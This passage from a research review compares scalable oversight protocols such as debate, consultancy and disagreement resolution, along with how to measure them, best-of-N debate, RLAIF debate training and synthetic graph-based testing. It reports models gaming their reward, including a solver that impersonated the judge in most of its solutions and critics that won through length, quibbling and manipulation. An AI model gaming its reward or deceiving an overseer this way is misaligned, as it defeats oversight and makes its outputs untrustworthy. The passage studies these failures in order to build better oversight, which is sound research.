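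The framework should also specify whether the judge may ask questions. Elasky and colleagues left out judge questions because they found no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary experiments. Kenton and colleagues left them out of debate because Khan and colleagues had found no benefit. In SOlib's trial, judges did much worse after questioning a consultant. But banning questions would rule out Hammond and Adam-Day's `nip` protocol, which depends on the verifier's questions and was one of their two best on code.

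Researchers could avoid much of this by reporting two results for each protocol. The first would use a few common judges of different strengths, with a common prompt and no training. The second would use whatever judge the designers prefer, with a fixed allowance of labelled examples for training it. The judge-alone baseline would need the same allowance, because Hammond and Adam-Day's improved training recipe helped the unaided verifier most. Protocols would be compared on the common judges, and the second result would show how much each one gains from a judge of its own.

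### Assigned and chosen sides

Like SOlib, Kenton and colleagues had the agent argue both sides of every question. They also wanted to know what happens when the agent chooses its side, because training with an oversight protocol could amplify the agent's own mistakes. To find out, they reused the existing conversations, asking the agent each question directly and counting a consultancy as "open" if the consultant's assigned side matched that answer. If the agent answers that Mia has 30 pencils left, the conversation in which it argued for 30 counts as open, and the one in which it argued for 42 is excluded. They selected open debates the same way.

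The same conversations can give very different accuracies under the two rules. Suppose the judge believes the consultant 80% of the time, whichever side it argues. With assigned sides, the judge is right 80% of the time when the consultant is right and 20% when it is wrong, for an average of 50%. On the closed tasks, the consultant's own answer was right 84% of the time, so under the open rule the same judge would score

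0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 70.4%.

The judge is no better at telling true from false, and the extra 20 points come from the consultant's knowledge. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar. Consultants who had chosen the wrong answer convinced judges as often as those who had chosen the right one.

An experimenter who runs both sides can report assigned and open results by also asking the agent which side it would choose. Running only the side the agent chooses loses the assigned results, because half of the conversations are missing. This is a good reason to make assigned sides the common condition.

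Assigning sides has a weakness, though. Judges did worse against consultants who had chosen a wrong answer than against consultants who had been assigned one. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because agents make mistakes on harder questions. If so, an average over all questions makes a protocol look safer than it is when the agent is sincerely wrong. The agents may also be too weak at arguing for wrong answers, because their developers had trained them to be honest, among other things. Kenton and colleagues would like to repeat the study with models trained only to be helpful.

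### A critic that may agree

Kenton and colleagues proposed letting each debater choose which answer to defend, so both could argue for the same one. Elasky and colleagues adopted the idea for their critic. They argue that consultancy is artificially weak when an agent must defend an answer it would reject, and that a consultant with a free choice is a fairer baseline. They had first tried a debate between two proposers, each with its own answer, but dropped it because neither had a reason to engage with the other if the judge scored each only on its final answer.

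Julian Michael objected that this was no longer adversarial debate and sounded more like a "scaffolded grader", a judge with some extra help. He accepted that open consultancy is in some ways a more realistic baseline, but argued that researchers should test the case where a system may be working against the judge, because that is the case scalable oversight is about.

Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format is not adversarial and described it as a "mixed-sum" game, in which the debaters' interests partly coincide. They said they hoped to train models on both this game and the zero-sum version that Michael prefers. They also sketched a reward scheme. If the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and neither gains or loses if they are right.

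The scheme gives the critic less reason to cooperate than it seems to. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and the critic is sure that the proposer's answer of 30 is right. Agreeing earns 0, so attacking the answer is better on average if the critic has a better than even chance of persuading the judge. If the critic instead thinks there is a 10% chance that both are wrong, agreeing earns −0.1 on average, and attacking is better once the chance of persuading the judge passes 45%. The critic stays honest only if the judge is hard to fool, which nobody knows before running the experiment.

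Elasky and colleagues also don't specify who decides that both debaters are wrong. If an answer key decides, the scheme needs labels, which are missing for the tasks that oversight is meant for. If the judge decides, two debaters who agree on a wrong answer lose only when the judge notices the error.

Michael's objection seems right about what the results show. Runs in which the critic gives its honest opinion can show whether a protocol produces good reward labels from today's models, which is what Elasky and colleagues set out to test. To learn whether the protocol still works against deception, researchers would also need runs in which the critic must attack right answers and endorse wrong ones.

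### Agents that may change their minds

Jiang and colleagues give the agents the most freedom. They had two strong models answer expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 on which the models disagreed and exactly one was right. The questions came from GPQA, from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects, and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They didn't assign either model an answer, so the wrong answer in each dispute is one that a model reached on its own.

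In their version of debate, each consultant defends its first answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, a consultant may adopt the other's answer, and the conversation stops when the two agree. Double consultancy also gives each consultant five turns, roughly matching the effort in the interactive protocols. The table gives judge accuracy, averaged over three datasets and two judges.

| Consultants | Better consultant alone | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
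|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 64.6% | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

The judge alone does very badly because it has to choose among all the options, on questions hard enough that strong models disagree. The consultants narrow the choice to two answers, one of which is right. Debate averaged 49.2%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two, so disagreement resolution's 12.9-point lead over debate is a lead over chance-level performance. Double consultancy, which needs no interaction, beat debate by almost 8 points.

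Always following the better consultant would have given 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution, but a judge in real use wouldn't know which consultant was better. To check that the protocol did more than reward deference to the stronger model, Jiang and colleagues dropped questions until each consultant was right on about half of those left. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons. It scored 60% to 77% on GPQA and SuperGPQA, where always following one consultant would now give about 50%, but only 34% to 52% on HLE.

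The HLE results show how models can agree on a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 63.6% of the original HLE questions in its pair, but after it talked to GPT-4o the judges scored only about 38%. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves and Claude in 46%, so wrong answers had many chances to spread in each conversation. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap" and warn that it could lead people to rely too much on AI systems.

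The judge hardly matters under this protocol. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, the consultants agreed in about 98% of conversations, and it accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. A common judge would make such results easy to reproduce, but mainly because the judge affects them so little. The score measures how often two models persuade each other of the correct answer, which is worth knowing if the models are honest.

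For this reason, a shared framework that only allowed natural sides would favour protocols that depend on trustworthy agents. Jiang and colleagues suggest testing a version of their protocol with assigned positions, which would allow a fairer comparison with debate. Natural disagreements are still worth including as a second condition, because a model defending a mistake it believes may be more persuasive than one lying on request.

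### Counting the cost of a protocol

Comparing protocols also means deciding how much help each may give the judge, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues saw no obvious way to adjust for differences in that help. A debate gives the judge more text than a single argument does and requires more work from the strong model.

Counting calls and words is a start. The next table does this for SOlib's protocols on one question, under these assumptions:

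- Every argument is 100 words long, the rule of thumb in SOlib's prompts.
- A turn is one message from one speaker, so a two-turn debate has one speech from each side.
- In consultancy, the client speaks first, its questions are 30 words long, and the judge model plays the client.
- The word count covers what the judge reads before its verdict, without the question and the two solutions, which are the same in every protocol.
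- The two debaters are copies of one model, so a single simultaneous debate serves for both sides. In sequential debate the agent always speaks first, so it needs two runs.
- Using the calculator takes no extra calls.

| Protocol | Agent calls per run | Judge calls per run | Words the judge reads | Runs for one ASD | Agent calls for one ASD | Published ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.235 |
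| Propaganda | 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1.229 |
| Consultancy, 2 turns | 1 | 2 | 130 | 2 | 2 | 0.367 |
| Consultancy, 4 turns | 2 | 3 | 260 | 2 | 4 | 0.283 |
| Simultaneous debate, 2 turns | 2 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 2 | 1.383 |
| Simultaneous debate, 4 turns | 4 | 1 | 400 | 1 | 4 | 1.423 |
| Sequential debate, 2 turns | 2 | 1 | 200 | 2 | 4 | 1.387 |
| Sequential debate, 4 turns | 4 | 1 | 400 | 2 | 8 | 1.366 |

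The amount of text the judge reads doesn't explain the scores. The judge reads more in a four-turn consultancy than in a two-turn debate, yet the consultancy's agent score difference (ASD) is about a fifth as large. If "turn" instead means a round in which both sides speak, the agent calls and words double for debate and consultancy, but the comparisons give the same results.

The budget matters more for the size of the experiment. With 8,000 agent calls, a researcher can run a four-turn sequential debate on 1,000 questions or a two-turn simultaneous debate on 4,000. Using four times as many questions halves the standard error, which is probably more useful than the extra speeches when leads are as small as debate's over the judge alone.

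A transcript doesn't show every model call a protocol uses. In Kenton and colleagues' main debates, each debater wrote four versions of every speech and another call picked the most persuasive. Three rounds with two debaters therefore took 30 calls (24 drafts and 6 selections) to produce six speeches. They describe this selection only for debate, and a consultant without it would have made 3 calls. Using a single draft didn't substantially reduce accuracy, so the extra calls probably don't explain debate's lead, but a reader who saw only the transcripts would count 6 calls instead of 30.

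A protocol that does better with fewer calls needs no adjustment for budget. This is the case in Elasky and colleagues' results for the three pairs on code and logic where debate helped. The table gives macro-F1 and counts one agent call each for the answer, the critic's opening and every later speech.

| Format | Agent calls | Gemini, logic | Opus, logic | Qwen 122B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
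| Answer only | 1 | 0.719 | 0.621 | 0.661 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 2 | 0.896 | 0.761 | 0.846 |
| Consultancy | 3 | 0.766 | 0.615 | 0.692 |
| Full debate | 6 | 0.906 | 0.773 | 0.833 |

Full debate uses twice as many calls as consultancy, so its lead could be due to the extra work. But an answer with one critique uses fewer calls than consultancy and still beats it by 13 to 15 points. The two further calls in consultancy go to the proposer defending itself, which seems a poor use of them. Elasky and colleagues also ran preliminary tests of double consultancy, in which a second consultant matches the work that goes into answers.

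If a framework fixes one budget, it should probably be the amount the judge reads, because running a strong model is getting cheaper but a person's reading time isn't. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words. *Synthetic scalable oversight*, a proposal for testing protocols on generated problems, similarly limits the number of claims the judge may rule on. Under a word cap, designers can use the words for one long argument, ten short ones or a list of cruxes.

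However, the right cap depends on the task. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that, in the original theory of debate, extra turns help only on more complex classes of problems. A limit that is generous for school maths could cut off a debate about a research proof before it reached the faulty step. But Jiang and colleagues suspect that long exchanges overload the judge on some very hard questions. Their debates could run to 1,500 words, while a disagreement resolution could end after one turn. Reporting each protocol at two caps, perhaps 200 and 1,000 words, would show whether its advantage depends on length.

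### What another group needs to know

A result is reusable if another group can run a new protocol under the same conditions and put the two scores side by side. This is roughly the minimum that it must report, with the current practice of the five frameworks:

| Item to report | Do the frameworks agree? |
|---|---|
| The questions, both answers, the labels and any questions left out | They all score against known answers, but they handle failed runs differently |
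| The judge's exact model, prompt and training, and its score without help | They all measure the judge without an agent's arguments, but there is no common judge or prompt |
| Who chose the agent's side, with separate results for right and wrong sides | No. The choice of side is the widest disagreement, and some publish only a combined score |
| The number and order of turns, what each speaker can see, and the word limit | They all describe the turns, but the numbers and limits differ |
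| Drafts per speech, and agent and judge calls per question | No common practice |
| Any training of the agents, including the reward | Only Hammond and Adam-Day train them |
| The judge's verdict or probability for every question | No common practice |

Small omissions can make a result impossible to reproduce. The prompts that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues print contain a placeholder where the word limit should be. In one of Jiang and colleagues' settings, 6 of 72 debates and 1 of 72 disagreement resolutions failed to finish, and they calculated accuracy only on the completed cases. Elasky and colleagues instead compared formats only on questions that every format had completed, which is safer because a protocol can't gain by failing to finish hard questions.

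Studies use different numbers of turns, but their findings on turns are more consistent. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting three turns to one, SOlib's trial found none between two and four, and Elasky and colleagues found none from rebuttals. Short debates are therefore a sensible default for models not trained in the protocol, though Kenton and colleagues caution that trained debaters might learn to make better use of later rounds.

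Studies should also report the order in which the judge reads the arguments. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often favour an answer because of its position, and more so in debate than in other protocols. They recommend randomising the order, and Jiang and colleagues ran every debate in both orders. Elasky and colleagues always put the critic's speech after the proposer's, so a judge that favours the last speaker would also favour the critic.

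## Testing protocols under optimisation and on generated problems

Even fully documented experiments usually test prompted agents on questions with known answers. Agents trained under a protocol will get better at winning by whatever means the judge allows, and experiments with prompted agents can't reveal what those means are. The slope of ASD against EAS only extrapolates from a few existing models, and Hammond and Adam-Day trained models with expert iteration, but on short programs with known labels. Researchers have recently tried to overcome both limits by selecting or training agents to win and by generating artificial problems of any size.

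### Selecting the most convincing answer

Training a large model to debate is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting from many sampled outputs in its 2026 post on best-of-N debate. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The critic must argue that the solution is wrong and the proposer must defend it, whether or not it is correct. A weaker model then judges each exchange by answering "yes" or "no". The proposer's chance of winning is the judge's probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

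"Best of *n*" means drawing *n* answers at random from the pool, with replacement, and keeping the one with the highest score. Nobody has to make the draws, because a formula gives each answer's chance of selection. For the answer ranked *r* from the bottom in a pool of *N*, it is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

In a pool of 50 answers, the top answer has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20. Raising *n* therefore optimises an agent more strongly for winning.

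The calculation starts with the critic. Each solution's value is the judge's average score over its critiques, and a stronger critic shifts the weight towards the critiques that lower the score most. The proposer then selects among its solutions by these values. Here is a tiny version for Mia's pencils, with invented scores for the two solutions:

| Solution | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average of the three | Strongest critique |
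|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (right) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| 42 (wrong) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.1 |

A proposer playing to win submits 42 without a critic and 30 with one, whether the critic is average or at its strongest.

Arcadia Alignment's main measure is proposer accuracy, the share of selected solutions that are correct. Judge accuracy matters less here, because a judge can make many mistakes and still push the proposer towards correct solutions, as long as its verdicts are informative on average.

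The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debaters, with its reasoning turned off, and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in the formal language Lean). To leave room for improvement, the researchers kept only questions that Sonnet got right in one to four of eight attempts.

| Task | Selecting solutions against the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
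|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Proposer wins more often but is right less often | Fewer wins, higher accuracy | Accuracy rises again |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises again |
| miniF2F-Lean | Signs of the same problem as on LiveCodeBench | Fewer wins, higher accuracy | More wins, lower accuracy |

On LiveCodeBench, persuasiveness and accuracy moved in opposite directions with only a judge, and adding a critic reversed this. On code and puzzles, debate also beat a proposer whose thinking budget matched the combined length of the longest critique and rebuttal, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the benefit. On the Lean proofs, the longer thinking budget worked better than debate.

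The researchers found no significant overall benefit from making the critic try harder. A prompted critic did about as well as one that selected its most damaging critique out of ten. Debate theory relies on an opponent who looks for the weakest point, so this result would count against it if the "unoptimised" critic were as weak as it sounds. But that critic is stronger than its name suggests, because the proposer's score averages all 50 critiques of a solution. In the pencil table, the proposer always chooses 30 when critiques are averaged. If it drew one random critique for each solution, 42 would score higher in four of the nine possible pairings. A follow-up by the team reached a similar explanation, finding that averaging over critiques had a large effect while picking the harshest had little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

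One of the published transcripts shows that selection can reward a critique that contains an error. The programming problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the single example in the question. A weak critique tried three points in a row, starting from the middle, and got 6 steps, which matched the formula. The judge then gave the solution a 59% chance of winning. A strong critique tried the same case and got 4, and the solution's chance fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a critic that successfully computed a counterexample, but the right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other. Both critics were off by one, and the judge believed the one whose mistake happened to count against the formula. The verdict was correct, but the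 same mistake would have led the judge to reject a correct formula.

The evidence has other limits. The judge answers in a single word, although letting it reason first changed little on LiveCodeBench. Sampling noise also grows with the strength of the critic, so it could hide a small benefit. Finally, best-of-N selects separately for each question, whereas an agent in training could learn one trick that works on every question. Best-of-N cannot find such a trick unless the model already uses it occasionally.

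The debater calls for the full set cost about $500 per question, or about $14,000 for 28 questions. Leaving out rebuttals cuts the debater calls from about 52,500 to 2,550. This smaller version would be affordable as a routine test in a shared library, and it could use any judge whose answer probabilities are available.

### What happens in real training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of training that best-of-N imitates, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the reward instead of a person. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Only the researchers saw the answer key. In the debate version, one model plays both the solver and a critic. The judge votes eight times. The solver's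 reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the rest.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

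The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. For Gemini 3 Flash on Elasky and colleagues' logic puzzles, the four counts give a coefficient of about 0.60 after consultancy and 0.83 after debate. In the maths training, the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

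These results support Arcadia Alignment's finding that a critic protects a weak judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, a rebuttal round also helped, as it did on Arcadia's code and puzzles. But the two groups disagree about whether the critic has to learn. In the DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, frozen critics did no better than no critic, and the team concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver.

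The difference may be due to how strongly each method optimises the solver. Arcadia Alignment suspects that a stronger critic helps only once the proposer has learned to beat a static one, and best-of-20 may not apply enough optimisation to reach that point. Arcadia Alignment's averaging over 50 critiques would also hide the weakness of a single frozen critic. The DeepMind evidence is preliminary too, so neither result is conclusive. Arcadia Alignment regards success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training. A frozen critic that succeeds under best-of-N but fails in training would be an example.

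Training also exposed a failure caused by the protocol itself. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce critics that manipulate the judge by default, unless designers restrict them. They report that concurrent work by Wells and colleagues found spurious critiques of this kind, even as the solver's accuracy rose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also lists preventing judge exploitation as an open problem, and tests panels of judges as one possible defence.

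Training can override an agent's prompt, which matters for every framework that relies on prompted agents. The DeepMind team prompted some critics to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and others to attack as hard as possible. After training, both kinds seldom conceded and often quibbled over the wording of the problem. A solver told to give wrong answers also ended up solving the problems properly, since that was the easier way to win. An experiment with prompted agents therefore measures only their behaviour before training, which can then change a lot depending on the reward rule. A critic that is allowed to agree with the proposer, like the one in Elasky and colleagues' design, would probably stop agreeing if its reward came only from winning.

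A training run can also fail to show anything about the protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models in prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, the estimator gives each a probability, and the prover picks the one whose probability it thinks is most wrong. This repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. The aim is to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error where nobody can find it.

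The estimator's probabilities stayed unreliable and the prover's rewards stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. Their measurements suggest a simpler explanation, at least for the smallest model. Its prover hardly changed during training, so its results can't show what the incentives would have taught it. Guan and Hou also list small models and shallow debates among the experiment's limitations. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, took four days to train for 120 rounds.

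### Searching for reward rules on random graphs

Synthetic scalable oversight, a technique from 2026, avoids that cost by removing language from the experiment. Its developers, who released their code as AgoraForge, represent a field as a graph of linked claims and train tiny agents to work on it. They can generate graphs of any size, and they know whether each claim is true because the program that generates the claims also sets their truth.

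So far the developers have built this for mathematics, and for cooperation instead of debate. Several agents try to prove or disprove target theorems. Each theorem appears in the graph twice, once as true and once as false, and the computer fixes in advance which version holds. The weight of a link between two statements sets how much a proof of one helps in proving the other. An agent sees only a small part of the graph. It can try to prove a statement, conjecture a new one, or estimate whether a statement is true and which others would help. It can also publish its results and send signals to the other agents.

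The graphs are randomly generated with the Barabási–Albert model, in which new points tend to attach to points that already have many links. This produces a few theorems with many links and many theorems with few, as in citation networks. A second random step samples the truth values and the weights jointly, so that a statement with a strong link from a true one is more likely to be true.

The agents are then trained by reinforcement learning under a given reward rule. The rule might reward every agent when a target is proved, or reward an agent for each statement it proves. The agents are neural networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters combined. On a machine with eight graphics processors, dozens of complete training runs take minutes. A rule's score is the number of targets its trained agents prove, with early proofs counting for more.

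Since scoring a rule is so cheap, a computer can search for better ones. The developers wrote the rule itself as a small network with under 500 parameters. It keeps three numbers for each pair of agent and statement, and updates them from two signals that the agents send and six facts about the situation, such as whether the agent has just proved the statement. An evolutionary search method called SHADE tried about 4,000 rules. The best one got targets proved more efficiently than three rules that the developers had written by hand:

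- a team reward, which pays every agent when anyone proves a target
- a prediction market
- a bounty for proving any statement at all

The result shows that the search works in its own artificial world. The developers hadn't yet connected their trained agents to real language models, which they regard as the ultimate test of whether that world is accurate. They also concede that a learned rule may be hard to interpret. A search through thousands of rules will tend to find some that exploit quirks of the graph generator, so the winning rule should also be tested on graphs from a different generator.

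### A debate about five claims

The developers have plans for debate but haven't reported any results for them. In the simplest version, every possible claim is a point in the graph. The judge has a first impression of each claim and a view of how the claims bear on one another. Two debaters, who know the whole graph, take turns showing claims to the judge. The judge then calculates the probability of the target claim from the claims it has seen. The correct answer is defined as the probability the judge would reach if it saw every claim.

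Suppose the target is "Mia has 30 pencils left", and the judge starts at 50%. There are four other claims, with invented odds for how believable each one is by itself:

- A: the three friends shared six pencils between them (3 to 1)
- B: the problem gives six pencils to each friend (9 to 1)
- C: "each" is a misprint (4 to 1)
- D: the publisher has confirmed the wording (19 to 1)

The target is true exactly when A is false. A and B can't both be true, nor can B and C, nor C and D.

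If the judge has seen A and B, three combinations are possible. A alone is true with weight 3 × 1 = 3, B alone with weight 1 × 9 = 9, and neither with weight 1 × 1 = 1. A is false in the last two, so the probability of 30 is (9 + 1)/13, or 77%. The same method gives the other figures:

| Claims in front of the judge | Probability that 30 is right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A | 25% |
| A and B | 77% |
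| A, B and C | 48% |
| All four | 74% |

The correct answer is therefore 74%. If each debater can make only one claim and the debater for 30 goes first, its best opening is B. Its opponent then avoids A, because A and B together would move the judge to 77%, and adds C or D instead. Neither is relevant to the pencils without A, so the judge stays at 50%. The outcome is the same if the other debater opens. With two claims each, the debaters make all four claims and the judge reaches 74%, so doubling the length of this debate cuts the protocol's error from 24 points to zero.

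Nobody could work out best play by hand on a graph with thousands of claims, so the plan is to train small agents to find it. A researcher could then track how the error changes as the problems grow. A more elaborate version would also search for the debate rules whose final estimate comes closest to the correct probability. Debaters could attach signals to claims, such as "this claim is a crux", and the judge could rule on only a limited number of claims. In a third version, debaters could also pay to run experiments, and rules would score well if they led to accurate predictions of certain target experiments at low cost.

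The example also shows two weaknesses of the model. Even after hearing everything, the judge gives 30 a probability of only 74%, and the model treats that as the truth. A judge with a lasting prejudice would therefore be scored as accurate. The judge also calculates perfectly from what it sees, so it is unaffected by length, bold type and impersonation, which are among the tricks that real agents learned in the DeepMind training runs. A protocol could look safe at every size in this model and still fail early in real training, unless the model's judge can also be fooled.

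### Whether random graphs resemble real arguments

The developers say that choosing the random graphs is the most important and the hardest part of the method. They warn that a debate protocol might look excellent if arguments cluster closely together and terrible if they don't. They chose their graph model for mathematics because it roughly resembles networks such as the internet and academic citations. That resemblance is weak evidence about the arguments in a debate, because people cite ideas they think are worth mentioning, while a debater can say anything.

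They propose three ways to make the graphs more realistic. The first is to fit the model to an existing collection such as mathlib, a large library of formal proofs in Lean. But mathlib's editors leave out duplicate proofs and useless theorems, and in graphs without useless theorems "pay for any proof" would look like a good rule, because every proof would be worth having. The second is to have language models write many statements about one problem and then say how they are connected. This costs more but includes more of the duplicate and useless material. The third is to compare the ideas that strong and weak models raise on the same task. Weaker models go off track more, so the difference might indicate what ideas even further off track look like.

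However, language models would describe only the arguments they produce when asked, and a debater in training may find others. A graph without the tricks that win debates would omit what matters most. Fitting the model to transcripts from agents already selected or trained to win might help, since those transcripts contain some of the tricks.

The developers' main check would be whether protocols rank in the same order in the artificial debates as in ordinary-language debates on questions with known answers. This requires reliable rankings from real experiments, and there are few. In SOlib's trial, consultancy did clearly worse than debate, but the differences between the four debate formats were within the noise. With only four protocols, a random ranking would be right one time in 24. A convincing check would need more protocols with clear gaps between them, tested on the same tasks with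 the same judges.

Even if generated graphs perfectly matched labelled problems, that match would cover only problems small enough to label. Generated graphs are meant to show what happens on larger problems, where there are no labelled examples to compare them with. The developers hope someone will prove how fast the error shrinks as debates get longer, but they note that such a proof could hold for one family of random graphs and fail for another. They want experiments on what real arguments look like to come first.
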